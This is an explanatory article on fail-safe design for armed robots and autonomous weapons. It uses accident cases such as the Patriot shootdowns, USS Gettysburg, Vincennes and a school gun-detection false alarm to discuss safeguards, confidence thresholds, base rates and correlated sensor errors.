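# Fail-safe design for robots that may use force when their sensing or decisions may be wrong

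## What does it mean for a robot that may use force to fail safely?

Fail-safe design means building a machine so that a fault leaves it in the least harmful condition available. When the wire to an old railway signal snaps, a counterweight pulls the arm to "danger" and the trains stop. Engineers call the condition a machine goes to after a fault its safe state. For most machinery, this is standing still with the power off.

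The idea is harder to apply to robots that may use force. These include armed drones, air-defence guns and missiles that can fire by themselves, sentry guns, and police or security robots with lethal or non-lethal weapons. Their ordinary function is to injure or destroy something, so an error that would be a nuisance in a warehouse, such as mislabelling a camera image, can kill someone. Some of them also defend people, who may die if the weapon fails to fire when it is needed.

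*Regulating Police Robots*, by Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari, adopts the "sense-think-act" description of a robot as a mechanical object that takes in its surroundings, processes what it senses and acts on the world. This definition is broad enough to cover both a bomb-disposal vehicle that an officer steers from down the corridor and a missile that finds its own target.

### Kinds of machine

People often sort armed machines by how much a person still does once the machine is running. With a remotely operated machine, a person steers and fires throughout. The best-known police case took place in Dallas on the night of 7 July 2016. Micah Johnson had shot dead five police officers at a protest, and police had cornered him in a community college building. After hours of negotiation and gunfire, the police chief, David Brown, asked his tactical team for a plan that would not expose more officers.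 *An Apparent First in U.S. Law Enforcement Use of Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (James, 2016) describes how officers used a bomb-disposal robot to place a pound of C-4 explosive behind a wall next to Johnson, then set it off, killing him. It was reportedly the first time that US police had killed a suspect with a robot. The Policing Project, a research centre at New York University's law school, knew of no second case when it wrote its model rules for police robots.

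The Dallas robot had a camera and an arm, and it made no judgements. Brown said that his officers "improvised this whole idea in about 15, 20 minutes" and that his only guidance on the size of the charge was not to bring the building down, according to DW's *Dallas police defend use of robot-bomb* (2016). Two students were hiding in the same building. Police later gave MuckRock 12 pages of training papers, described in *Dallas Police release training materials regarding its now infamous bomb robot*. The only instruction in them was a set of seven slides from 2003, which didn't cover using the robot as a weapon. These papers don't prove that the officers took no precautions, and officials refused wider requests for records during the investigation. The investigation ended when a grand jury declined to bring charges, as CBS News' *Officers Who Killed Dallas Police Ambush Sniper Will Not Face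 Charges* reported. As far as the public record shows, every safeguard that night depended on the officers' judgement rather than the robot's design.

For weapons that do more by themselves, the usual definitions come from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. A semi-autonomous system may find, track and rank possible targets, time the shot and steer the missile, but it engages only targets that an operator has selected. With the American Javelin anti-tank missile, for example, the gunner locks the heat-sensitive seeker onto a vehicle, fires and takes cover while the missile steers itself. The department also classes some munitions that lock on only after launch as semi-autonomous, provided the crew's procedures make it as likely as possible that only the chosen target is in the seeker's view when the seeker switches on. Protection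 against hitting something else then depends largely on the crew's aim and timing rather than on the missile.

An operator-supervised system selects and engages targets by itself, but a person can intervene and stop it. The standard example is the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends warships at close range. The U.S. Navy says it automatically searches for, detects, evaluates, tracks and engages missiles and aircraft that have got past a fleet's other defences, and assesses whether it has destroyed them. NAVSEA, the Navy's ship-systems command, says a land version defends against rockets, artillery shells and mortar bombs.

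Some weapons are fully autonomous after launch. The crew of an Israeli Harpy, a small explosive-carrying aircraft, send it to an area where it circles until it detects an enemy radar, then dives on that radar without anyone having chosen it individually. Under the department's definitions, a general class of targets, such as one model of tank, does not count as a group that an operator has "selected". Operator-supervised weapons also count as autonomous, since they need no further input once a crew has switched them on.

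These labels describe how a machine is run more than the machine itself. Hall (2017), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety*, points out that the degree of autonomy may vary as a system goes in and out of contact with its operators. A radio failure can therefore turn a supervised weapon into an unsupervised one without anyone choosing this. Similarly, Isaacs and colleagues describe police robots that an officer drives for one task and that patrol alone for another.

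The official categories are also under review. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, describes a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, but none had appeared by the end of September, according to RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»*, a Russian-language summary of Washington Post reporting. The Pentagon also revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 to envisage "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. That would be a step from semi-autonomous towards operator-supervised practice, though a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

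### One decision, from sensor to release

Suppose an operator-supervised gun guards an airbase against attack drones. Its radar picks up a small object two kilometres away, which is in fact a farmer's crop-survey drone.

The radar and a camera first turn echoes and light into a track, meaning a position, a speed and a heading. Misperception can begin at this stage if heavy rain or a flock of birds produces a track where there is no aircraft, two objects flying close together merge into one track, or an enemy feeds the sensor false signals (spoofing).

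Software then classifies the track by comparing its speed, height and shape with known patterns. It attaches a label and a score, such as "attack drone, 0.92". For the survey drone, this is a false positive, a report of a threat where there is none. A false negative is the opposite error, in which the software labels a real attack drone as harmless. The score is meaningful only within the system's operating limits, meaning the places, times, target types and conditions for which its makers designed and tested it. If nobody tested the gun near farms, there is little evidence that a score of 0.92 is reliable there.

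The next step is the decision to engage. Suppose this gun fires unless a crew member vetoes the shot within ten seconds. Operator confusion can then lead to an unintended shot, because a crew member who thinks the gun is waiting for approval will do nothing. Lost communication can have the same result, because the crew's veto never reaches the gun. Human override, a person's ability to stop, veto or take over the machine's action, therefore depends on the display and the communication link as much as on the person.

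Arming makes the gun able to fire. Designers put many of their interlocks at this stage. An interlock is a device or rule that blocks an action until set conditions are met, such as a stop that prevents the gun from firing while the barrel points at the control tower, regardless of how the software has labelled what it sees. Release is the last stage, when the firing signal goes out and the rounds leave the barrel. The crew or the machine can undo every earlier stage until then, but after release the crew can only prevent further bursts.

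A software error can corrupt a track, swap a label, keep an expired permission active or send the firing signal early. One safeguard is a runtime monitor, a simple, separate component that checks a complex controller's behavior and overrides the controller when it is about to break a limit.

Once the survey drone has been labeled an "attack drone", every later stage that relies on the label inherits the mistake, and an interlock that checks only whether the label is present adds no protection against a wrong one. A check helps to the extent that it uses different information. Even then, a single cause can make several supposedly independent safeguards fail together, which is called a common-cause failure. Hall mentions enemy jamming of both sensors and communication links. The same interference could blind the gun's radar and cut off the person who is supposed to notice the error. Hall adds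 that machines lack the common sense and general frame of reference that a person would use to judge faulty data.

### What counts as a failure

The Department of Defense defines a failure as an "actual or perceived degradation or loss of intended functionality", or an inability to perform as intended or designed. Besides broken parts, the causes it lists include human error, faulty interaction between people and machines, coding errors, degraded communications, cyber-attack, jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. By this definition, the gun that shoots down the survey drone has failed even if every component worked. Because the definition includes "perceived" failures, a gun also counts as having failed if its crew wrongly think it is broken.

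The directive is meant to prevent unintended engagements, in which force falls on people or things that the commander or operator "did not intend to be the targets". The definition also includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow, so a strike on the intended target can still count. Because the definition depends on what people intended, it fits some errors awkwardly. If an officer picks the wrong building from a map and the missile hits it exactly, no safeguard against a malfunction in the missile would have helped.

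A failure is therefore different from an unintended engagement. A gun that jams has failed but has hit nobody. The department says that minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, and that it "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". The directive sets design requirements and an approval process but gives no number for "acceptable". A weapon that never fires would have no false positives but would be useless, so any claim that a weapon fails safely needs two error rates, one for engaging when it should not and one for not engaging when it should.

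### When stopping is not safe

An industrial press is an easy case for fail-safe design. If a worker's hand breaks the light beam in front of the ram, or if the beam's sensor loses power, the clutch releases and a spring-loaded brake stops the ram. The control circuit does not have to distinguish between the two events, because stopping is right in both cases and reduces output only slightly.

An air-defence gun has no single state that is safe in every situation. On 30 January 2024 a missile fired by Houthi forces in Yemen came within a nautical mile of the American destroyer Gravely before the ship's Phalanx gun shot it down, as a senior defence official confirmed in Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024). Lendon, in *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship*, describes the Phalanx as a last line of defence. At an assumed speed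 of 250 metres a second, the missile was a little over seven seconds from the ship. If a fault had switched the gun to "hold fire" in that time, the gun could not have fired on anything by mistake, but the ship might have been lost.

When stopping a machine after a fault would itself be dangerous, engineers use fail-operational design, which keeps the machine working. A second computer, a spare power supply or a sensor of another type takes over. Airliners have duplicated flight controls for the same reason. But a fault can also be what causes a weapon to keep firing, so the designer has to separate faults that only weaken a gun from faults that corrupt its data about what it is shooting at. A gun with a damaged radar should probably hold fire in a home port under an airline route but keep operating in the Red Sea during an attack. The least harmful state depends on what is around the gun,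 which it can no longer detect reliably after a sensor fault.

A munition in flight cannot stand still, so every option ends with it coming down somewhere. It can continue to the target, steer for open ground or water, disarm its warhead, or destroy itself in the air. Each of these can cause harm in some places. Fragments fall on whatever is below, and a disarmed missile still lands with the weight and speed of its airframe.

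A security robot can usually hold back without causing serious harm, and it has no life of its own to defend. If a patrol robot's software mistakes a phone for a pistol, the robot can stop, back away and call a guard, though this may cause a delay, let an intruder escape or leave the robot damaged. Police can also use robots in ways that don't injure anyone. *California Deputies Used Drone With Magnet to Disarm Suspect During Standoff* (2026) reports that sheriff's deputies in Sacramento County used a magnet on a drone to take a weapon from a suspect.

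Withholding force is not safe in every case. Supporters of armed police robots point to emergencies such as an active shooter, where delay could cost lives. The Policing Project sets out that argument but calls for a moratorium on all robotic force against people, because oversight of the police is weak and there is little research on the effects. In Dallas, Brown judged that waiting was too dangerous for the officers. James quotes an expert with the opposite worry, that removing officers from the consequences of force makes force easier to use. Both can be right, because a robot that the police are willing to lose makes it easier to wait and also easier to use force.

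Safeguards act in roughly the order of the chain. Operating limits come first, restricting where a crew may switch the machine on and against what targets. A threshold then sets the minimum confidence required for a classification. A graded response follows a fixed sequence from warning to weaker and then stronger force, with a check before each step. Interlocks block arming and release until their conditions are met, while a runtime monitor checks the software throughout. A human can override the system up to the moment of release and, for some missiles, shortly afterward. When the system detects a fault at any of these points, it enters its safe state, provided its designers have identified one.

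## What has happened when such systems misjudged?

Official inquiries have examined several accidents in which an air-defence weapon fired at the wrong target. In most cases at least one safeguard was in place, but its information was incomplete or wrong. Software that recognises objects in camera images has a shorter record, including a false gun alarm at an American school in 2025 and a fatal drone strike in Ukraine in 2026.

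### Friendly aircraft that gave no answer

Armed forces tell their own aircraft from enemy ones largely through an automatic radio exchange called identification friend or foe (IFF). A radar site, ship or aircraft sends a coded question, and a transponder on the other aircraft replies. A correct reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply is much weaker evidence that it is an enemy, because a friendly aircraft whose transponder is broken won't reply either.

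Late on 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a US Army Patriot, a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, destroyed it and killed both crew. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (Ministry of Defence, 2004), a summary of the British inquiry, reports that the Patriot's operators were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their screen showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Such missiles home in on radar transmitters. The operators sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, got no reply and fired in self-defence. They had about a minute to decide, and they followed their rules of engagement.

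The board of inquiry traced the wrong symbol to the Patriot computer's criteria for classifying anti-radiation missiles. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many such missiles available worldwide, and a Tornado starting its descent met them. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. It also judged that the computer would probably have changed the symbol if the crew had held fire a little longer, since the aircraft's path was changing. But the army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training had not focused on spotting false alarms.

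Identification friend or foe (IFF) should have prevented the error, but it failed both on the aircraft and at the battery. The board concluded that the Tornado's encrypted transponder had a fault, most likely in its power supply. The crew didn't know, because some power failures produced no warning in the cockpit. Ground staff had tested the transponder before engine start and found it working, but the board found no firm evidence that it responded to any query during the mission. Coalition aircraft also carried a simpler, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it into the battery's equipment.

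The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. The board thought this might have made it harder for them to get the missing codes. It also left them without the wider picture of the airspace, which would have made them more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly. One late shipment weakened two safeguards, a small example of common-cause failure. The lack of an IFF reply from the broken transponder also had two effects. It was one of the signs the Patriot's computer used to classify the aircraft as a hostile missile, and it then appeared to confirm that classification.

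On 2 April another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18, this time after classifying it as a ballistic missile. The pilot, Nathan White, was returning to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk and died instantly (The Register, 2004). The main public analysis of both shootdowns comes from the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. Its full report is classified, and the published summary does not explain how the system mistook a fighter for a ballistic missile. The panel said there was often too little data to determine exact causes.

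The panel found that the Patriot's settings did not suit the war it was in. The operating procedure was largely automatic and crews had learned to trust the software, which was a sensible design for a heavy missile attack. But in 30 days of fighting, the Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, so almost everything in the sky was friendly. The panel also found that encrypted IFF had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. It recommended protected return routes for aircraft and more operator control over what a battery does.

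IFF failed again on 22 December 2024, in the Red Sea. During a Houthi attack, the crew of the US cruiser Gettysburg mistook two F/A-18 Super Hornets for anti-ship cruise missiles and fired missiles at them as they came in to land on the carrier Harry S. Truman. The two aviators in the first jet ejected before the missile struck, and rescuers recovered them. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet.

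TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* draws on the Navy's investigation to describe how little reliable information the crew had to check their judgement against. The ship's IFF had failed on and off during the deployment, sometimes displaying out-of-date returns. Link 16, the data link through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had dropped out repeatedly in the days and hours before the shootdown. The ship had reduced its main radar's coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing. The radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its radar.

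A crew that knew about these separate problems could have allowed for them. But the sailors on watch did not know that IFF was not working, because reports of the fault had not travelled properly up the chain of command. They therefore took the lack of a friendly reply as a sign that a jet was not friendly.

Human override also failed. Crew members ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. For almost five minutes after someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, the officer in charge of the watch gave no order to hold fire, according to investigators quoted in Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos*. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group and had taken no part in planning the air strikes the group carried out on 21 December, hours before the shootdown.

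U.S. Fleet Forces Command's summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the shootdown to a lack of joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and poor cohesion in the group, but does not mention the equipment. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the investigators put the most blame on the commanding officer and criticised the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology. Yet a Navy officer told reporters, including TWZ's, that the IFF problem was in software and affected ships "across the board". The Navy says it has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, the combat system that tracks targets and controls weapons on its cruisers and destroyers. The captain could have made a better decision with what he had, but another captain on a different ship would have faced the same IFF fault.

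### Correct data, wrong conclusion

On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz, the Aegis cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas to Dubai. All 290 people on board died.

Navy investigators led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared the ship's recorded data with what the crew remembered. The recordings showed an aircraft climbing steadily and sending a civilian transponder code. People in the ship's operations room had reported an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them. The aircraft did not reply to radio warnings. The captain, who had minutes to decide while also running a surface battle, acted on the crew's reports.

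Fogarty found that Aegis had worked as designed, and he pointed to stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of the data. Someone had reported an F-14 early on, and later information seemed to fit that report. But the displays made the mistake easier, because they showed altitude as a number without indicating whether it was rising or falling. An operator had to remember one reading and compare it with the next during the fight.

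The Vincennes case complicates the lesson of the Patriot cases. The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control because the Patriot system had mislabelled aircraft and crews had gone along with it. The Vincennes operators had that control, and they overrode a machine that was right. Adding a person helps only if that person can see the relevant facts in time, a problem that later research on Patriot crews examined.

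### Guns that fired in the wrong direction

On 4 June 1996, during a naval exercise in the Pacific, an American A-6 attack aircraft was towing a practice target for the Japanese destroyer Yugiri. The ship's Phalanx gun locked onto the aircraft instead of the target and shot it down. Both crew members ejected and survived. Investigators concluded that the ship's gunnery officer had given the order to fire too early, while the aircraft was still in the area the gun could engage.

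The A-6 was a fast object within range, and the Phalanx could not detect that it was there to help. A rule against releasing the gun until the tow aircraft was clear protected the A-6, but one person's early order removed that protection. A physical or software interlock that kept the gun from firing until the aircraft had left the area would not have depended on that order.

On 12 October 2007, a South African Oerlikon GDF-005, a twin-barrelled anti-aircraft gun, killed nine soldiers and injured others during a live-fire exercise at Lohatla. The gun swung away from its intended direction of fire and shot along the line of neighbouring guns. The South African military's inquiry blamed a mechanical failure. Early press reports had suspected the software because the GDF-005 can aim under computer control, and people still cite the accident as a case of a robot going out of control.

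Nothing at Lohatla kept the gun's barrels within a safe arc. A rigid stop that prevents the barrels from turning towards friendly positions protects the soldiers beside the gun against a broken part, a software error or a confused gunner. Of all these accidents, Lohatla is the one where the simplest kind of interlock could have made the most difference.

### An alarm that people had already cancelled

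On the evening of 20 October 2025, police officers pointed guns at a 16-year-old student outside Kenwood High School, near Baltimore. He had been holding a bag of crisps. The school system uses Omnilert, software that searches security camera images for possible guns and alerts staff. The software does not control weapons, so any force would have come from the police.

Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) sets out the sequence:

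- At 7:04 p.m. Omnilert sent its alert.
- By 7:06 trained safety staff and a police liaison had looked at the image and cancelled the alert.
- At 7:17 the school's principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after hours.
- At 7:23 the first officer arrived, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

The human check cancelled the alert within about two minutes, but the armed response still began eleven minutes later. Fifteen people received the alert, ten of them in the police department. The principal received alerts only for information, but nothing prevented the principal from making a phone call in response to one. According to The Baltimore Banner, Maryland's inspector general for education later explained that the principal missed the cancellation after opening the alert from a text message and enlarging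 the picture on a phone. The inspector general found that zooming in like this could cause a user to overlook the text cancelling the alert.

Accounts differ on what triggered the alert. A company spokesperson blamed the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image. The inspector general concluded that the alert came from the position and angle of the student's hand, with an unidentified object sticking out slightly beyond the fingers, and not from the bag. The two explanations call for different repairs, because better handling of glare would not fix a program that reacts to the way people hold things. The student's family also suspected racial bias. The inspector general found none in the software, but the student's grandfather still doubted that the principal would have called the police about a white student.

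School officials said that Omnilert had worked as intended, which is fair for software meant to flag possible guns for people to review. The safeguard failed at a later step. Cancelling an alert has to block every route to armed force, including a call from someone who never saw the cancellation.

### A drone that nobody could call back

On 6 July 2026, about six small Russian Molniya drones flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine. One drone hit a wall after failing to clear an apartment building, and exploded near people sheltering below. The explosion killed a 19-year-old student and two men, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. Ukrainian officials and drone experts told The New York Times that human operators had sent the drone to the petrol station, and that its onboard software was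 meant to choose the exact point to hit, most likely the propane tanks.

Several pieces of evidence support the claim that AI guided the drones. They carried cameras but no antennas through which an operator could steer them, and Ukrainian air-defence crews detected no radio signals from the group. As El País' *Un dron ruso completamente guiado por IA mató a tres civiles ucranianos* explains, a drone on an ordinary autopilot can also fly a fixed route without an antenna, but it would not need the Nvidia Jetson Orin that investigators found, a small computer powerful enough to run image recognition. The computer's contents were not encrypted, and Ukrainian officials said they could view the terrain pictures the drone used to navigate and the code listing the kinds of objects it was trained to recognise and attack.

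The evidence also has gaps, and nearly all of it comes from one side in a war. The reporters photographed Jetson computers inside the wreckage of two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model from those pictures. But Meduza's *NYT* (2026) points out that the newspaper did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. The code would show what the drone was able to choose, but it is weaker evidence that the drone had already picked a target when it hit the wall. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, said the strike would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with self-targeting software killing civilians.

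The strike is a poor example of mistaken recognition, because the operators had chosen a civilian petrol station as the target and software that worked perfectly would have hit its propane tanks. Only the collision was unintended. The drone had no radio link, so nobody could have stopped it after launch, whether because civilians came into view or because it was flying too low. Its makers had included no human override, unlike those of drones that have a link but continue an attack after losing it. Some of the other drones failed to explode and came down largely intact, but there is no evidence that a safety feature disarmed them.

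### Recent losses without final findings

On the third day of the war with Iran, in March 2026, three US F-15E fighters crashed in Kuwait, and all crew members ejected safely. US Central Command at first said Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake. A preliminary inquiry then pointed to the pilot of a Kuwaiti F/A-18, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Zee News' *US-made Kuwaiti jet mistakenly shot down 3 US F-15s*. The Congressional Research Service now counts the three aircraft as friendly-fire losses, according to Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026). Kuwait opened its own investigation, but no final report appears to be public. The Gettysburg shootdown is the only recent friendly-fire loss among these cases with a published official investigation.

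On 4 December 2026 the United States lost an F-16 near Iran. Gordon (2026), in *Friendly Fire Believed Responsible for Downed F-16 Near Iran*, reports that another American fighter is believed to have shot it down. The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Probes Alarming New Theory in F-16 Downing* reports that officials had not yet ruled out enemy fire or a mechanical fault.

If these accounts are accurate, a pilot fired in both cases. The cases would then show how easily people misidentify aircraft in crowded airspace, which is useful for comparison, but we would learn little from them about weapons that select targets by themselves.

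### Why the cases do not give a rate

The Patriot's record in 2003 is unusual because the Defense Science Board published both the accidents and some of the background numbers, but the error rate varies widely with the comparison used. Two friendly aircraft were lost in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000. But the panel's summary describes eleven targets that the Patriots fired at, nine enemy missiles and two friendly aircraft, so almost one target in five was friendly. Neither figure is the chance that a Patriot will misjudge an aircraft it detects, which would require knowing how many aircraft the radars observed and how often a false label appeared and then went away. The panel estimated the possible observations in the millions and published no count of false labels.

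The school system's alerts are another partial exception. The inspector general found that staff had received thousands of them since 2023, and that fewer than 1% required a call to the police. These figures show how much sorting the reviewers had to do, but not how many guns the software missed.

Near misses are even harder to count. The public learned about the second Super Hornet because the Navy was already investigating the loss of the first. A US official told CNN that near-fratricides "have been common in the Strait of Hormuz" during the Iran war, but gave no number. Secrecy and slow inquiries make counting harder. The Navy heavily redacted its report on the Gettysburg. The Tornado investigation took 12 months, partly because British investigators struggled to get American technical data in a usable format, according to the *Select Committee on Public Accounts Twenty-First Report*.

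Accident reports also leave out the occasions when a safeguard worked, such as when IFF identified an aircraft correctly. Three of the accidents described above involved IFF, but this may be because air defence relies on it heavily, not because it is worse than other safeguards. The cases therefore show how safeguards can fail, but not which safeguard fails most often.

### The cases by failed safeguard

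On the Vincennes and at Kenwood, correct information was available before anyone fired or drew a gun, but it did not reach the person who acted. With the Tornado and the Gettysburg, crews treated the lack of a reply as meaningful. Preventing the Yugiri and Lohatla accidents would have required much less judgement, because a fixed limit on when or where the gun could fire would have been enough. None of the published accounts describes a machine that detected its own fault and went to a safe state, so these cases don't show whether the safe state was well chosen. The outcome of the 2023 Cruise robotaxi accident did depend on that choice, but it involved a car rather than a weapon.

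| Safeguard that failed | Case | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Identification check | Tornado, 2003 | The aircraft's transponder was faulty and the battery lacked the backup codes. |
| Identification check, then human override | Gettysburg, 2024 | The watch team did not know that IFF was down, and calls to cease fire had no effect. |
| Operating limits | US Navy F/A-18, 2003 | The Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack, but friendly aircraft filled the sky. |
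| Human judgement | Vincennes, 1988 | The crew misread largely correct data during a surface battle. |
| Rule on when to fire | Yugiri, 1996 | An officer gave the order before the tow aircraft was clear. |
| Limit on direction of fire | Lohatla, 2007 | Nothing kept the barrels inside a safe arc after a mechanical failure. |
| Human cancellation | Kenwood, 2025 | The principal missed the cancellation and reported the alert by another route. |
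| Human override | Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | The drone had no radio link through which anyone could stop it. |

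## How sure should the robot be before it acts?

The crews that shot down the Tornado and the Super Hornet treated weak evidence as strong. A designer can set in advance how probable it must be that an object is a real threat before the robot acts. The rule for choosing that minimum is simple, but estimating the probability is hard, and a machine's own confidence score can be badly wrong.

### The threshold rule

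Let p be the probability that the object is a real threat. If the robot acts, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, and the mistake costs C_FP, the cost of a false positive. If it holds back, it is wrong with probability p, and the mistake costs C_FN, the cost of a false negative. The expected costs are:

- acting: (1 − p) × C_FP
- holding back: p × C_FN

Acting has the lower expected cost when (1 − p) × C_FP is less than p × C_FN. Rearranging gives the threshold:

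p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If wrongly acting is 99 times as bad as wrongly holding back, the robot should be at least 99% sure that acting is right before it acts. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%.

The same rule appears wherever someone must act on an uncertain prediction. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) derives it for donated kidneys, where a model helps decide whether to offer an organ to patients in the usual order. The threshold there is two-thirds when one error is half as bad as the other. For weapons, *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) uses signal detection theory, the study of how to tell signals from noise. It assigns a value to each of the four possible outcomes, including the two correct ones, and a designer can give a large negative value to classifying a civilian as a target.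 C_FP is then the difference in value between classifying a harmless object correctly and incorrectly, and C_FN is the same difference for a real threat.

The rule does not always call for caution. For a patrol robot, C_FN is often small and the threshold high. On a warship under attack, a missed missile could kill many of the crew. If the navy judged a miss to be four times as bad as a wrong shot, the threshold would fall to 0.2, and a crew following the rule would fire at some objects that were probably harmless. Anyone who finds that unacceptable has to give wrong shots more weight or set a minimum threshold that applies whatever the calculation gives.

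### Who sets the costs

An engineer or a policymaker can change how often each type of error happens by moving the threshold, as *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) points out. The people who move it may not be the people harmed by the errors.

British police use software to compare pictures of unknown suspects with about 19 million custody photographs. In September 2024 police chiefs learned that it was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. According to Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, the National Police Chiefs' Council then raised the match threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. But the share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%, police forces complained about losing leads, and the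 council reversed its decision the next month. Although the forces could see the leads they had lost, people wrongly matched at the lower threshold had no way of knowing, and nobody has counted how many of them the police questioned.

One threshold can also produce very different error rates for different groups. A news report in the AI Incident Database says that testers measured false-positive rates of 0.04% for white subjects, 4% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects at a lower setting. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the same tests leads with the finding that, at the setting the police use, the software found the right person in over 99% of searches when that person was in the database. But software that rarely misses the right person can still suggest many innocent people as matches. The Home Office stresses that trained staff check every match and that the software decides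 nothing by itself. It has also bought a replacement that it says can run without significant differences between groups.

The threshold rule also works backwards, since an accepted error rate implies how bad one kind of mistake is judged to be relative to the other. In 2024 anonymous Israeli intelligence officials described Lavender, a program that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants for bombing. Nover reports in *Israel's lethal AI* that the army used it despite a known error rate of 10%, and that it identified 37,000 potential targets. Lavender listed targets for people to act on and controlled no weapon. If the 10% means that one in ten people on the list was not a militant, then using the list without further checks treats wrongly killing someone as at most nine times as bad as missing a militant. No official has published such a ratio, and the army may never have calculated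 one. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, argues that analysts should confirm an identification by other means, such as phone signals or human sources, unless the certainty is close to 100%. It adds that a low threshold could make a campaign effectively indiscriminate.

### When real threats are rare

As an invented example, suppose a detector scans 10,000 people, of whom 10 are real threats. It flags 99% of the threats and clears 99% of everyone else. The detector therefore flags about 10 real threats and about 100 of the 9,990 innocent people. A flagged person has only a 9% chance of being a threat, far below a threshold of 99%.

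How often a detector's alarms are right depends on both its accuracy and the base rate, meaning how common real threats are. Before the scan, the odds that a given person is a threat are 10 to 9,990, or 1 to 999. An alarm from this detector is 99 times as likely for a threat as for an innocent person, so it raises the odds to 99 to 999, or roughly 1 to 10, which means about 9% of alarms are right. If half the people scanned were threats, 99% of alarms would be right. In 2003, the Patriot systems were set up for a high base rate but were used where real threats were rare.

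A second sensor can greatly reduce false alarms. If each sensor wrongly flags 1% of innocent people, and their errors are fully independent, the chance that both flag the same innocent person is 0.01 × 0.01. A robot that acts only when both sensors agree would therefore still wrongly flag about one in 10,000 innocent people.

If 10% of each sensor's errors come from a shared cause, such as fog or a power supply fault, both sensors are wrong together for 0.1% of people, which is about ten of the innocent. The remaining errors are independent and coincide for about one more, so both sensors are wrong about roughly eleven innocent people in total. Adding a third sensor with the same weakness hardly changes the result.

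| Sensors that must agree | Innocent people flagged | Real threats flagged | Chance that a flagged person is a threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 99.9 | 9.9 | 9% |
| Two, fully independent | 1.0 | 9.8 | 91% |
| Two, sharing 10% of errors | 10.8 | 9.8 | 48% |
| Three, sharing 10% of errors | 10.0 | 9.7 | 49% |

None of these arrangements reaches 0.99. Three fully independent sensors would, but a designer relying on them has to show that they are independent. Separately written versions of a program can also share mistakes, which limits how much they help. Each extra sensor also makes the robot miss slightly more real threats, because any one sensor can block the alarm.

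### More frames from the same camera

A camera produces perhaps 30 frames a second, but successive frames show the same object from nearly the same angle in the same light, and the same software examines them. If the software mistakes a phone for a pistol in one frame, it will probably do so in the next. So if each frame has a 1% chance of a false alarm, three in a row will happen far more often than the one time in a million expected if the errors were independent.

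When the errors in any two frames have a correlation of ρ, averaging n frames reduces random error only as much as averaging n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent frames would. With a hypothetical correlation of 0.9, averaging the 30 frames in one second of video is equivalent to averaging about 1.1 independent frames.

Extra frames help against errors that change quickly, such as blur or electrical noise. Waiting also helps if the scene changes in a relevant way, as the Tornado's flight path did.

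### A person as the second sensor

Designers often count a human check as an independent one. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) tabulates the outcomes when either the operator or the machine can forbid an attack. A protected person or object is harmed only when both fail to recognise the protection, which is one of the four possible combinations of judgements. However, a mistaken veto from either also stops a lawful attack.

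The table shows which combination is dangerous but not how often it occurs. It is more common when the operator relies on the machine, which can be rational. The ResQu model implies that an operator with a reliable system should need less evidence of their own to engage once the system has labelled something a target. The operator is then more likely to be wrong when the machine is wrong.

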